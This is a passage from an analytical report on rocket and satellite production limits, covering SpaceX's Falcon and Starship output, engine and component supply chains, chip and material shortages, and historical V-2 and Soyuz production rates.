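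Blue Origin's BE-4, which burns methane, is closer to Raptor in size. When the company opened its engine plant in Alabama in 2020, it planned to make up to 42 a year. In 2025, two New Glenn flights used seven each and one Vulcan flight used two, so 16 new BE-4s flew. Blue Origin may have built many more for later flights, because both rockets have flown far less often than planned.

RS-25, the hydrogen engine of NASA's Space Launch System, has about the same thrust as Raptor 2. NASA awarded Aerojet Rocketdyne $1.16 billion in 2015 to restart production, with a goal of four engines a year, according to Interesting Engineering. Each Space Launch System rocket uses four RS-25s and discards them, so that goal would support one launch a year. SpaceX's reported 2022 rate for Raptor would produce four engines in four days. A development RS-25 was still on the test stand in October 2026, according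 to *Hot Fire! NASA Tests Powerful Artemis Moon Rocket Engine* (SunkenCiv, 2026), a repost of a Space.com video description.

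## Upper stages, Starship vehicles and the launch rate they allow

Every launch uses one booster and one upper stage, so a company that reuses neither can fly only as often as it builds both. Reuse relaxes the limit for each stage separately. If L is the number of launches in a year, then

L ≤ U + R and L ≤ B × f

where U is the number of new upper stages, R is the number of flights on used upper stages, B is the number of boosters in the fleet, and f is the number of flights each booster makes in a year. Whichever right-hand side is smaller sets the launch rate, though stages left over from the previous year can raise it for a while.

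Falcon 9 does not reuse its upper stages (R is zero), so its 165 launches in 2025 required 165 new ones, or one every 2.2 days. The same launches required only eight new boosters. Booster reuse has therefore shifted the limit on launch rate from booster production to upper-stage production.

How much reuse helps depends on how many times a vehicle can fly and how long it needs between flights. If a company launches 100 times a year with boosters that last 20 flights each, it has to build five boosters a year to replace the worn-out ones. It needs a fleet of nine if each booster can fly once a month, but 50 if each needs six months between flights, and it has to build most of those 50 before it can reach 100 launches a year.

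### Falcon 9's upper stages

SpaceX builds Falcon 9 at Hawthorne, California, and makes about 70 percent of it in-house, according to the research firm Sacra. The upper stage is much like a shortened booster with one engine instead of nine, and SpaceX makes it with much of the same tooling. Workers weld sheets of aluminium-lithium alloy into cylinders, close the ends with domes, and install the engine, the electronics and the helium bottles that keep the tanks under pressure. The stage then goes to McGregor for a test firing and on to the launch site. SpaceX has not published how long each step takes or how many stages the line could build in a year.

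The 2025 launches needed 173 new stages, including the eight new boosters. Without reuse, they would have needed 330, half of them boosters, which are much larger than upper stages. Reuse has probably freed a good deal of floor space and welding equipment at Hawthorne for building upper stages.

Every Falcon launch uses up an upper stage, so the number of launches is an unusually good measure of upper-stage production. There were eight Falcon launches in 2016, 91 in 2023 (63 for Starlink and 28 for customers, according to Sacra) and 165 in 2025. Output doubled every 2.0 years up to 2023 and every 2.3 years after that, growing much faster than output of Starlink satellites or Merlin engines. The 2016 figure is low partly because of a launch-pad explosion, but the rise from 91 to 165 in two years can't be a start-up effect.

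That growth has stopped. SpaceX (2026) reported 78 launches in the first half of 2026 in its second-quarter results, compared with 84 a year earlier. If these totals include Starship tests, as the company's count of 170 missions for 2025 does, Falcon launches fell from 81 to 77. The busiest quarter in the results was the second of 2025, with 46 launches, a rate of about 180 a year. Unless SpaceX was using up a stock of finished upper stages, its upper-stage production line can support that rate. No public information shows whether it could support a higher one.

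The decline may well have been deliberate. SpaceX told investors that it was moving its main production and development resources to Starship, and its research spending on rockets and spacecraft rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $2.0 billion in the first half of 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) also attributed the space division's growing loss to Starship. Launch pads are another possible cause. Falcon flew from three pads in 2025, and each averaged one launch every 6.6 days. One of them, Launch Complex 39A in Florida, shares its site with a new Starship pad, and construction there could have prevented some Falcon launches. The drop in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the upper-stage line has reached its maximum output.

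### Mass to orbit

SpaceX launched over 2,200 tonnes in 2025, more than 80 percent of the world total. All other companies and governments together launched at most about 550 tonnes. From its founding to the end of March 2026, SpaceX put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit, more than a third of it in the final 15 months.

The average Falcon 9 flight in 2025 carried about 13 tonnes, but the load depends heavily on whose satellites it carries. In the first half of 2026, according to SpaceX's results, 61 launches of its own payloads carried 908 tonnes, or about 15 tonnes each. The 17 customer launches carried 132 tonnes, or about eight tonnes each. Customers often buy a whole rocket for a satellite that doesn't fill it, or need a higher orbit, which reduces the load a rocket can carry. So a year with more customer launches can have more launches overall but carry less mass.

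If nearly all of the 908 tonnes was Starlink satellites, the 1,589 launched in that period averaged about 571 kilograms each, which further supports the trade figure of 575.

The total mass launched fell from 1,102 tonnes in the first half of 2025 to 1,041 tonnes in the first half of 2026. SpaceX needs Starship to raise it much, because a full load of Starlink satellites is already close to the most a Falcon can lift while still landing its booster.

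### Starships built and flown

Starship first flew in April 2023. Scientific American counted two flights that year and four in 2024. Another five followed in 2025 and four between May and November 2026.

| Year | Flights | New ships flown | New boosters flown | Flights on used boosters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2025 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2026, to November | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
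| Total | 15 | 15 | 13 | 2 |

SpaceX has caught three boosters with the arms of its launch tower, on Flights 5, 7 and 8 (Smith 2026, *SpaceX Catches a Starship*). It flew two of them again. All three were older versions, so each of the four flights of the current version, V3, needed a new booster.

SpaceX has built more Starship vehicles than it has flown, and serial numbers roughly indicate how many more. The first flight used Ship 24 and Booster 7, and the fifteenth, in November 2026, used Ship 42 and Booster 22. Serial numbers therefore rose by 18 for ships and 15 for boosters in 43 months, or about five ships and four boosters a year. These counts include vehicles that SpaceX scrapped or lost on the ground, such as Ship 36, which exploded on a test stand in June 2025.

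Ship production was uneven over this period. Flight 6 used Ship 31 in November 2024 and Flight 11 used Ship 38 in October 2025, according to Spaceflight Now's *Starship • Flight 11*, a rate of almost eight ships a year. Over the next 13 months, ship numbers rose by only four as SpaceX changed to V3. Ships take months to build, so flight dates only roughly indicate when the factory finished each one, but the slowdown is large enough that the new model probably caused much of it.

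Annual production of ships and Falcon upper stages is much closer by mass than by number. An empty ship weighs more than 100 tonnes and an empty Falcon upper stage about four, so five ships a year add up to at least 500 tonnes and 165 Falcon stages to roughly 660.

### The first orbital flights

The first two Starship V3 flights were suborbital. Flight 13, on 24 July 2026, released 20 production V3 satellites, and its ship was the first to survive splashdown intact, according to Astronomy's *SpaceX launches Starship test flight 'lucky number 13'* (2026).

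Flight 14 reached orbit in September with the first 26 V3 satellites meant for service. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX's next Starship launch will lift off on Sept. 22*, had reported a planned flight of about ten hours. The ship came down in the North Pacific after a little over three hours and almost two orbits. SpaceX did not try to recover it.

Flight 15 lifted off on 13 November and released another 26 V3s. The ship stayed up for 22.5 hours and 14 orbits, then returned to the launch site in Texas, where the tower caught it. SpaceX had hoped to recover both stages, but the booster automatically diverted to the sea. Boyle (2026), in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*, attributed the diversion to an alarm in the fuel system, while Smith wrote that the guidance system had detected that the booster was out of position. Both reported that SpaceX was still looking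 for the root cause.

SpaceX has recovered one ship from orbit and reused none, so R in the formula is still zero for Starship, as it is for Falcon. On 16 November, Gene (2026), in *Elon Musk is already planning a bigger Starship*, reported that the recovered ship could fly again within weeks. By 21 November, Musk had decided to put it on display instead, according to Wall (2026), in *SpaceX will retire 1st Starship upper stage ever caught by 'chopsticks'*.

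The loads were also well below the promised 60 satellites. Twenty-six V3s, at no more than 1.67 tonnes each, weigh at most 43 tonnes. That is less than half of what SpaceX designed the vehicle to carry, but nearly three times the load of a typical Starlink launch on Falcon. SpaceX has not explained the smaller number. It may have wanted to risk fewer satellites on a test flight, or it may not have had more ready.

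### One ship a day

SpaceX's stated goal for its Starship factory in Texas is one ship a day. The factory has averaged about five a year since 2023, so output would have to rise 73-fold, or a little over six doublings. If output doubled about every two years, as Falcon upper-stage production did, reaching the goal would take about 13 years.

To build each Starship upper stage, the factory rolls stainless steel into rings nine metres across, welds the rings into cylinders and stacks them. Workers then cover one side with roughly 18,000 heat-shield tiles. At one ship a day, they would have to attach a tile about every five seconds around the clock. If each ship took 60 days from first weld to the end of testing, 60 ships, each 52 metres tall, would be in progress at any time.

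SpaceX has already built some of the space for this, including a factory for high-volume production and several tall assembly halls, so the first few doublings could come faster than they did for Falcon. But the design is still changing. Gene reported that the next version, V4, would be 40 percent longer and have nine engines, which would mean new fixtures and another period of low output. V4 could be worth the interruption, since SpaceX says it might carry 200 tonnes. At that payload, it would need 25 percent fewer upper-stage engines for each tonne delivered than V3, which has six engines and carries 100 tonnes.

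SpaceX's largest plans require 10,000 flights a year. Even if the company built one ship a day, each ship would have to fly about 27 times before it wore out.

### Launching 70 V3 satellites a week

If SpaceX built V3 satellites at the rate it built V2 Minis in early 2026, 70 a week, it would build 3,640 a year. Carrying them at 60 per Starship would take 61 launches.

If SpaceX discarded every ship, it would need 61 new ships a year and, at six engines per ship, about 364 engines. If each ship flew ten times, it would need about six new ships and 36 engines a year. The booster has 33 engines, so reusing it saves even more engines.

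| Case | New ships a year | New boosters a year | New engines a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX discards both stages | 61 | 61 | 2,370 |
| Boosters fly ten times, ships once | 61 | 6 | 560 |
| Both fly ten times | 6 | 6 | 240 |

Even the last case would require more Raptors than the roughly 120 to 160 a year that SpaceX has recently made. The middle case is within the 800 to 1,000 a year that SpaceX set as the target for its Texas engine plant. Recovering boosters would therefore achieve most of the reduction in engine demand that the plant needs, but the ship factory would still have to produce 12 times as many ships a year as it has averaged since 2023.

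SpaceX told investors that it can launch V3 satellites, and make meaningful progress on its AI computing satellites, without reusing ships. That is plausible for the first few hundred satellites, but much less so at the scale the company wants. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, ten gigawatts of AI satellites a year would weigh 100,000 tonnes and take 1,000 launches. Without reuse, SpaceX would have to build almost three ships a day.

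The result depends as much on the satellites as on the rocket. With only 26 V3s per launch, as on the first two orbital flights, 3,640 satellites would take 140 launches. But if Redmond could make only 21 V3s a week with its present resources, because each takes more work than a V2 Mini, 18 full launches a year would be enough. That is still more than four times as many flights as Starship made in 2026.

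Musk's target of about 1,000 V3 satellites in orbit around the second quarter of 2027 is harder to meet. After Flight 15, SpaceX had launched 52 into orbit. To launch the other 948 by the middle of May, it would have to make 16 flights in six months with 60 satellites on each, or 37 flights with 26 on each. It made four flights in the six months that ended with Flight 15.

### Pads, propellant, refurbishment and licences

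A launch pad could probably handle more Starship flights than it does now. Falcon's three pads averaged 55 launches each in 2025, and a Starship pad that matched them would almost cover the 61 launches in the example. Matching them may be harder for Starship, which is far larger and whose tower may also have to catch both stages and clear them. Smith reported that the first launch from Florida could come in 2026, and SpaceX has announced a third site in Vermilion Parish, Louisiana. Musk envisions thousands of launches a year from these sites. Three pads at Falcon's rate would allow only 165, so reaching thousands would take many more pads or many more launches from each.

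Propellant would become a problem later. Each flight burns about 5,000 tonnes, nearly four fifths of it liquid oxygen. If a lorry carries 20 tonnes, each launch needs 250 loads, and 61 launches a year would need about 42 loads a day. SpaceX plans to build plants beside its launch sites to separate oxygen from air and liquefy methane, and says it still has to secure a sufficient power supply. At 10,000 flights a year, the rockets would burn 50 million tonnes of propellant, including about 11 million tonnes of methane.

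Refurbishment is the least certain of these limits because SpaceX has so little experience of it with Starship. Space Launch Now's *Starship* lists two flights for Booster 15, on 6 March and 13 October 2025, 221 days apart. Spaceflight Now reported that 24 of its 33 engines flew both times, so SpaceX had to supply nine others. A booster that flew every 221 days would make 1.65 flights a year, so 61 launches a year would need a fleet of 37. At four new boosters a year, SpaceX would take nine years to build that many, even if it lost none. Booster 15 probably spent much of the 221 days waiting for the test programme, so SpaceX should be able to refly boosters far sooner. Its experience with Falcon supports this, since one Falcon booster has reflown 34 times.

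Ships are harder to reuse because they return at orbital speed. On Flight 15, three of the satellites released by the ship carried cameras to inspect its heat shield, as Boyle (2026) reported in *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*. The closest precedent is NASA's five space shuttles, which returned from orbit 133 times in 30 years, according to Smith, or roughly once a year for each shuttle. If Starship needed as long between flights, 61 launches a year would require about 61 ships. SpaceX expects to refly ships in under an hour but has not yet reflown one.

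In May 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved up to 25 Starship launches a year from Texas, and its environmental review for Launch Complex 39A considered up to 44. Together these would cover the 61 launches. The FAA can also delay the next flight after an accident. It had to close its investigation of Flight 12, which flew in May 2026, before SpaceX could attempt Flight 13 in July, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16* (2026).

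No yearly cap currently limits the launch rate. SpaceX made four Starship flights in 2026, far fewer than the 25 allowed from Texas alone. The flights were usually seven or eight weeks apart, far longer than a working pad should need. The tightest limit is probably the supply of vehicles ready to fly, including the time engineers take to correct faults after each test. The ship numbers rose by four over the same four flights, so there is no sign that SpaceX has a stock of unused V3 ships. It may be building slowly on purpose, since ships finished too early would lack the latest corrections. If finished ships begin to accumulate in Texas while flights stay two months apart, the limit will have moved from the factory to the launch site.

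## Components and materials that limit output

A factory can only assemble what its suppliers deliver. If each unit needs an amount a of some input, and suppliers can provide an amount S of it a year, that input allows S/a units a year. A unit needs all of its inputs, so the most the factory can build is the smallest of these ratios:

maximum output = min(S₁/a₁, S₂/a₂, …, Sₙ/aₙ)

A shortage of a cheap part can stop a production line as completely as a shortage of an expensive one, as Boeing found when it ran short of fasteners for its 787 airliner.

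The 21 military communications satellites that Lockheed Martin launched in October 2025 were designed to carry four laser terminals each, or 84 in all. ISS Tracker's *Optical terminals still a bottleneck in Pentagons proliferated constellation* reported that a shortage left each with three, or 63 in all. The German company Tesat delivered 42, and the other 21 presumably came from the second supplier, CACI. At four per satellite, 63 terminals would have been enough for only 15 satellites. Lockheed launched all 21 by installing three on each, so the satellites can pass less data to each other and have fewer routes for sending it.

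S is harder to estimate for a whole industry because other buyers want the same parts, some parts fail inspection, and suppliers expand. For example, Denain and Rivière expect output of precision reducers, the parts that limit humanoid robot production, to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand jumped. A ceiling calculated from today's supply therefore holds for only a year or two.

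### Solar cells

Satellite makers have traditionally used gallium arsenide solar cells, which usually sit on a thin wafer of germanium. The best convert 33 percent of sunlight into electricity, compared with a little over 20 percent for an ordinary silicon cell, and they last longer under radiation. A Starlink V3 satellite needs about 20 kilowatts, which would require roughly 45 square metres of gallium arsenide cells or 67 of silicon.

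Few companies make gallium arsenide cells for space, and the Journal of Space Commerce names Boeing's subsidiary Spectrolab and the German company AZUR SPACE as the leaders. Spectrolab has delivered more than 6.5 million cells. The European Space Agency forecasts that 20 million cells would supply 32 megawatts, or 1.6 watts each. At that average, all the cells Spectrolab has delivered would power about 520 V3 satellites, equal to about seven weeks of production at Redmond's rate of 70 satellites a week.

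Germanium supply would limit output even if the cell makers expanded. A germanium wafer 0.15 millimetres thick weighs about 800 grams per square metre, so a V3 with gallium arsenide cells would need 36 kilograms of germanium, before any waste from cutting. Refiners produce perhaps 200 tonnes a year worldwide, enough for about 5,600 V3s or 1,100 of SpaceX's planned 100-kilowatt AI satellites if makers of optical fibre and infrared lenses got none. SpaceX's long-term goal would require a million of those AI satellites a year.

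The large constellations have therefore gone back to silicon. ESA's market study of solar generators and cells lists Starlink, Amazon's constellation, Guowang and Qianfan as silicon-based, and attributes silicon's return to its low cost and the limited supply of gallium arsenide cells. Rocket Lab owns a gallium arsenide cell maker, SolAero, but has added silicon arrays. According to Converge Digest, it is offering them for data centres in orbit. Factories that make panels for use on the ground produce hundreds of gigawatts of silicon cells a year. SpaceX would need only 73 megawatts of cells to build 3,640 V3s a year.

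Silicon solves the shortage of cells but not of finished arrays, which still have to fold up, survive launch and open in orbit. *How Power System Supply Chains Are Constraining the Mega-Constellation Era* (Turner, 2026) reported lead times of 18 months. The American manufacturer Sierra Space was tripling its capacity to 150 kilowatts a year, enough for seven V3s. The Dutch company Airborne had agreed to make 40 panel arrays a month for Airbus. If each satellite carries two, that would equip 240 satellites a year, fewer than SpaceX's Redmond factory builds in a month. These suppliers are sized for traditional satellite orders, and SpaceX avoids depending on them by making its own arrays.

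### Export controls on gallium and germanium

China refines nearly all of the world's new gallium and more than half of its germanium. In 2024 its commerce ministry barred, in principle, exports to the United States of items with both civilian and military uses that are related to gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials. In November 2025 the ministry suspended the ban for a year. It has now extended the suspension by only two months, to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

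Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on exports to American military users, or for military purposes, remains in force despite the suspension. This complicates supply for solar cell makers with both military and civilian customers. Spectrolab, for example, whose cells power both GPS satellites and Mars rovers, would have to keep Chinese metal out of its military products or find another source for all its products.

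A Chinese researcher quoted by Global Times called the extension a sign of goodwill. The extension is less useful for planning, because a company that orders an array today with an 18-month lead time will not receive it until long after January. Silicon cells contain neither metal, which gives satellite makers another reason to prefer them. Many radio amplifiers on satellites contain gallium, though much less than a full set of solar panels.

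### Laser terminals and military satellites

Shortages of laser terminals have affected American military satellites for years. The Space Development Agency planned to launch its first trial satellites in 2022 but began only in 2023, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). DefenseScoop (2025) reported that supply chain problems largely caused the delay.

Supply problems also held up the next group, which began launching a year late. According to GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), the agency learned after the main design reviews in 2023 that a component from a supplier shared by several contractors had to be redesigned and requalified. Two contractors changed suppliers, and one of the contracts then needed another design review nearly a year after the first. The agency also awarded two contractors $40 million in incentive fees to help keep the revised schedule.

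Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Development Agency Faces Challenges Scaling its Growing Constellation* reported that laser terminals and encryption devices were the scarcest parts. Encryption devices for military satellites need government approval, so a contractor can't replace them with commercial ones. In *The Space Industrial Base Capacity Gap*, Turner (2026) counted only four suppliers of laser terminals, one of which, Mynaric, now belongs to Rocket Lab. Turner also reported that Lockheed's long-range plan has satellite deliveries rising by 632 percent, so demand for terminals should grow quickly.

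The shortage is not due to a physical limit on how fast lasers can be made. The agency's February 2022 order for 126 communications satellites would have needed 504 terminals, at four per satellite. SpaceX needs 210 a week for its own satellites, so its factory makes 504 in about two and a half weeks. SpaceX's task is somewhat easier, because its lasers mostly connect to others of its own design, while the agency needs terminals from competing makers to work together.

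Some of the agency's missile-warning satellites need large infrared sensors made from wafers that must stay very flat. A supplier told GAO that larger wafers are slow and delicate to manufacture. Contractors could join smaller wafers instead, but the joins would leave gaps in the sensor's image.

### Chips, wheels and thruster gas

Satellites use many antenna chips, but Starlink customers' terminals use far more in total. In spring 2026, almost 19,000 new customers a day needed a terminal, compared with about ten new satellites a day. Satellites would use more chips overall only if each one needed more than about 1,900 times as many as a terminal. A shortage would therefore probably slow terminal sales first, and SpaceX could give its satellites priority.

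Electronics that resist radiation are scarcer than ordinary ones. Chipmakers produce them in small batches, often with older technology, and charge far more for them. Satellites in low orbit receive less radiation than those higher up, and constellation owners can tolerate losing a few. SpaceX uses some hardened parts and protects its other electronics with shielding and backup systems. It had already made a similar trade-off in its rockets, where, according to Sacra, it replaced a $100,000 industry-standard radio with a $5,000 commercial one.

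Reaction wheels are motor-driven wheels that turn a satellite without using propellant. At four per satellite, a common number, building 70 satellites a week requires about 14,600 wheels a year, whereas the traditional space industry bought them by the dozen. But a wheel is mainly a motor, bearings and a carefully balanced rotor, all of which much larger industries know how to make, so a company could set up a line to make more with fairly ordinary machines.

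Thruster gas is the clearest case of avoiding a material limit by substitution. An electric thruster strips electrons from a gas and uses electric fields to expel the charged atoms at high speed. Xenon works best because its atoms are heavy and easy to charge, but the world produces only some tens of tonnes a year. If each satellite carried 30 kilograms of gas, Redmond's 3,640 satellites a year would need 109 tonnes. SpaceX used krypton in its first Starlinks and switched to argon with the V2 Mini. Argon makes the thruster less efficient, but it makes up almost 1 percent of the air.

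Argon, krypton and xenon all come from plants that separate air, mostly to obtain oxygen and nitrogen. The air that yields the 4,000 tonnes of liquid oxygen for one Starship flight contains about 220 tonnes of argon, 57 kilograms of krypton and seven kilograms of xenon. At 30 kilograms per satellite, that is enough argon for more than 7,000 satellites and enough krypton for just under two.

### Metals, castings and propellants for rockets

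Rockets use little metal by the standards of other industries. A thousand Raptor 3 engines weigh at most 1,700 tonnes. Even if they were made entirely of nickel, they would use less than 0.06 percent of the more than three million tonnes mined each year, and copper is more plentiful. At SpaceX's goal of one ship a day, Starship's upper stages would need about 40,000 tonnes of stainless steel a year, allowing a little for waste, while steelmakers produce around 60 million tonnes. SpaceX chose steel over carbon fibre for Starship, and it can buy steel in almost any quantity.

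The difficulty is shaping the metal. Only a few foundries and forges can make large, flawless parts from nickel alloys, and they also supply makers of jet engines and gas turbines. SpaceX adds to this competition because it powers its data centres largely with gas turbines. Printing parts avoids the foundry but takes machine time. If an engine needed 20 days of printing in total, making 1,000 engines a year would occupy 67 large printers, each working 300 days a year.

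American aerospace suppliers have grown slowly. PwC reports that output of aerospace products and parts rose 30 percent in five years, a rate that doubles output in 13 years. A wider group of industries, including shipbuilding and railway equipment, was using 74 percent of its capacity in December 2025. In principle, this group could make 35 percent more without new plants, but some foundries may already be full, and much of the group's equipment could not make rocket parts.

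Starship's heat shield tiles have almost no other market, so SpaceX can't rely on a larger industry for them as it does for steel. Each ship uses 18,000 tiles, so building five ships a year takes 90,000 tiles, and building one a day would take 6.6 million a year. SpaceX makes the tiles itself and would have to build nearly all the extra capacity. Reusing ships would reduce the number of new tiles needed, provided the tiles survive each return from orbit.

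The propellants are common. Even 10,000 Starship flights a year would burn methane equal to only about 0.4 percent of the world's natural gas production. Oxygen comes from the air, but separating and liquefying it takes roughly half a megawatt-hour of electricity per tonne. Producing the oxygen alone for those flights would take more than two gigawatts of continuous power, so electricity is more likely than raw material to limit output at the plants SpaceX plans beside its launch sites.

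Solid rocket motors, which power many missiles and the strap-on boosters of rockets such as Vulcan, depend on ammonium perchlorate. This salt supplies the oxygen and makes up about 70 percent of the propellant. In 1988 an explosion in Nevada destroyed one of the two American plants that made it, and a replacement opened in Utah the following year. The industry later shrank to a single main American producer, AMPAC. A perchlorate shortage would limit missile makers and SpaceX's competitors but not SpaceX, because Falcon and Starship burn only liquid propellants.

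### What making parts in-house changes

SpaceX is commonly said to make roughly 80 percent of Starship itself, compared with 70 percent of Falcon 9. These figures are only a rough guide to how much SpaceX depends on suppliers, because neither is clearly defined and shares by cost, mass and number of parts could differ a great deal.

A company that makes a scarce part in-house can expand production of it alongside its main line, without waiting for a supplier to believe its forecast. The military satellite makers had to persuade laser companies to invest for orders that might not continue, while SpaceX could decide for itself how many lasers to make. But SpaceX has to pay for the factory, which has no other customers if demand falls.

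If a company builds its own lasers, the formula has to include the optics, chips and metals that go into them instead of the finished lasers. SpaceX told investors that some key materials and products come from only one or a few suppliers, that qualifying new suppliers takes time, and that late or faulty deliveries have affected production in the past.

AI processors are the largest item SpaceX cannot make. The company has no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers and buys graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, by individual purchase order, so a supplier could serve other customers first. If each of its 100-kilowatt AI satellites carried one 72-processor Nvidia computer, ten gigawatts of satellites a year would require 7.2 million processors. SpaceX acknowledges that orbital computing at scale requires significantly more chips than the company can now obtain.

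### Terafab

SpaceX's proposed solution is Terafab, a chip factory it announced with the carmaker Tesla in March 2026. The chipmaker Intel joined in April. The long-term goal is to produce one terawatt of computing hardware a year, 1,000 times the total capacity that SpaceX's COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II data centres had when the company filed to sell shares. One type of chip would go into Tesla's cars and robots and another into SpaceX's satellites. SpaceX still expects to buy a significant portion of its computing hardware from others.

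In May, Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla's Terafab deal is far from done* reported that the partners had agreed only on a framework, without a timeline or spending commitments, and that Tesla and Intel were free to leave. By August the project had a site in Grimes County, Texas, and planned initial spending of $16.8 billion, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). Evertiq also reported that the plant would cover more than 100 million square feet and employ at least 3,000 people. That is about one worker for every 33,000 square feet, so the 3,000 is probably a minimum for an early phase.

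Terafab can't supply the AI satellites that Musk wants to launch in 2027, and its investment schedule suggests that it may not supply many before the 2030s. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, an investor newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the project's sworn schedule has $40 million of property in place in 2026 and the heaviest years of investment from 2028 to 2037. The newsletter puts the full cost at $119 billion, so the property in place in 2026 would be about 0.03 percent of the total. It also estimates that the county agreement would let the company abandon the project today for roughly $10 million.

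Even a finished Terafab would depend on other companies. The most advanced chips require machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML's output would limit Terafab's, and Terafab would have to compete for the machines with every other leading chipmaker.

### How long the limits would last

The time needed to end a shortage matters more for forecasting growth than the size of the shortage. The periods below are rough judgements that assume a buyer with plenty of money.

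| Time to relieve | Inputs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Months | Stainless steel, argon, methane, silicon cells, reaction wheels | Larger industries already make the material or the main parts |
| One to four years | Solar arrays, laser terminals, encryption devices, castings, heat shield tiles, ammonium perchlorate, liquid oxygen at very high flight rates | Makers need new plants or equipment, and often new qualification tests |
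| Longer | AI chips, gallium and germanium from outside China | Factories take many years to build, or output depends on another industry |

Denain and Rivière's figures for building factories support the lower end of the middle group. They found that a new plant usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, or six to nine at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. American companies can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. The laser terminals support the upper end, because Lockheed was still short of them for its satellites in October 2025, more than three and a half years after the order.

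Cheap and capable AI engineers would probably help most with that middle group. They could redesign a faulty component in days and write the test plan at once, but vibration and temperature tests would still take as long as the hardware needs. They would help less with gallium and germanium, which refineries obtain mainly as by-products of processing aluminium ore and zinc. A higher price encourages refineries to recover more of these metals from the ore they already process, but few would process extra zinc just for the germanium.

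## Rocket and missile production from the V-2 to Minuteman and Soyuz

Decades before SpaceX existed, governments were buying large rockets by the hundred. Germany built about 6,000 V-2 missiles, nearly all between January 1944 and March 1945. Around 1980, the Soviet Union made about as many engines a year for one family of space rockets as SpaceX needed for Falcon 9 and Starship in 2025. Today's rates may therefore be low only because nobody has ordered more rockets, though the older rockets may have been so much simpler or less reliable that they make a poor comparison.

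### The V-2

The V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile. It was 14 metres tall and carried a one-tonne warhead, and its single engine burned alcohol and liquid oxygen. The German army developed it at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. After British bombers attacked Peenemünde in August 1943, the government moved production into tunnels near Nordhausen, in central Germany, and named the factory the Mittelwerk.

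Concentration camp prisoners enlarged the tunnels and made up most of the assembly workforce. During the first winter they slept underground beside the blasting, with little water and with oil barrels for toilets. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp*, nearly 6,000 had died or been sent away on transports of dying prisoners by the beginning of April 1944. The SS hanged prisoners for sabotage, often with little proof. In *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor*, Neufeld (2020) estimates that 20,000 to 25,000 of the 60,000 people sent to the whole camp system died there. He attributes at least 10,000 of these deaths to the V-2 program and most of the rest to other tunnelling projects. The missile itself killed fewer people, a little over 5,000 on the Allied side.

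V-2 assembly in the tunnels began in late December 1943, four months after the first prisoners arrived. The managers achieved this speed by working thousands of people to death, so it does not show how fast a normal factory could start.

The online compilation *German V-Weapon* gives monthly output. The Mittelwerk built 50 missiles in January 1944, 437 in May, 86 in July, and more than 600 a month from September to February, peaking at 690 in January 1945. The compilation is poorly sourced, but better sources support it. The museum gives 600 to 700 a month from September. Grigorieff's *The Mittelwerk/Mittelbau/Camp Dora* counts 4,575 missiles from August 1944 to March 1945, 3 percent fewer than the compilation. Estimates of the total range from 5,789, in Encyclopedia Astronautica's *V-2*, to the compilation's 6,422, which includes 505 from Peenemünde.

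At 650 missiles a month, the Mittelwerk finished 150 a week, about twice the number of satellites SpaceX builds at Redmond. Each missile weighed roughly three tonnes without propellant or warhead, so the factory produced about 23,000 tonnes a year, 11 times Redmond's output.

Early growth was again a poor guide to later output. From January to May 1944, output doubled every 1.3 months. At that pace the factory would have built about 3,800 missiles in September, but it built 629. According to the museum, output fell in the summer because officials intervened over how long the missile was taking to work properly, and because the aircraft company Junkers took over 40 percent of the tunnels to make engines.

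Grigorieff describes a line about 700 metres long. Missiles lay on railway bogies and moved down one tunnel while workers attached the engine, the tail and then the guidance section to the tanks. At the end, a crane stood each missile upright in a hall more than 15 metres high for its final tests. Parts were not fully interchangeable, so technicians had to match each combustion chamber to its own pumps and valves and test-fire the assembled engine. If they fired every engine, they needed about 150 firings a week to produce 650 missiles a month. That is six times the number that observers counted at SpaceX's McGregor site in one week of 2025, though a V-2 engine had less than a third of a Merlin's thrust.

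Early V-2s took nearly 13,000 hours of labour each, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. The museum's staffing figures for late 1944 give 7,000 to 9,000 prisoners and German employees, who worked 12-hour shifts six days a week, or about 312 hours a month each. At 650 missiles a month, that is an estimated 3,400 to 4,300 hours per missile. Labour per missile probably fell less than threefold, though, because this estimate leaves out the many subcontractors who made parts, and the 13,000 hours may include them.

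Encyclopedia Astronautica reports that 169 of the 1,359 missiles fired at London, or 12 percent, failed, and lists the overall failure rate as unknown. Prisoners sabotaged some missiles, but the museum doubts that this explains the frequent failures of a weapon "riddled with technical problems".

### The R-7 and Soyuz

The Soviet R-7 first flew in 1957 as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and its descendants include the Soyuz rockets that still carry crews to orbit. A factory in Samara has built them since 1959, and RussianSpaceWeb's *The Soyuz rocket family* lists 12 versions. The basic rocket has a central core and four strap-on boosters, each with one engine. Engineers added a third stage to make the Vostok and Soyuz launchers and a fourth to make the Molniya.

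American intelligence agencies estimated the factory's annual output. *Soviet Military Production, 1975-88* (CIA, 1989) lists the CIA's figures beside those of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The table estimates 1980 engine output from both sets of figures, excluding small steering engines.

| Rocket | Built in 1980, CIA | Built in 1980, DIA | Engines on each | Engines that year |
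|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vostok | 7 | 5 | 6 | 30 to 42 |
| Soyuz | 45 | 45 | 6 | 270 |
| Molniya | 12 | 10 | 7 | 70 to 84 |
| Total | 64 | 60 | | 370 to 396 |

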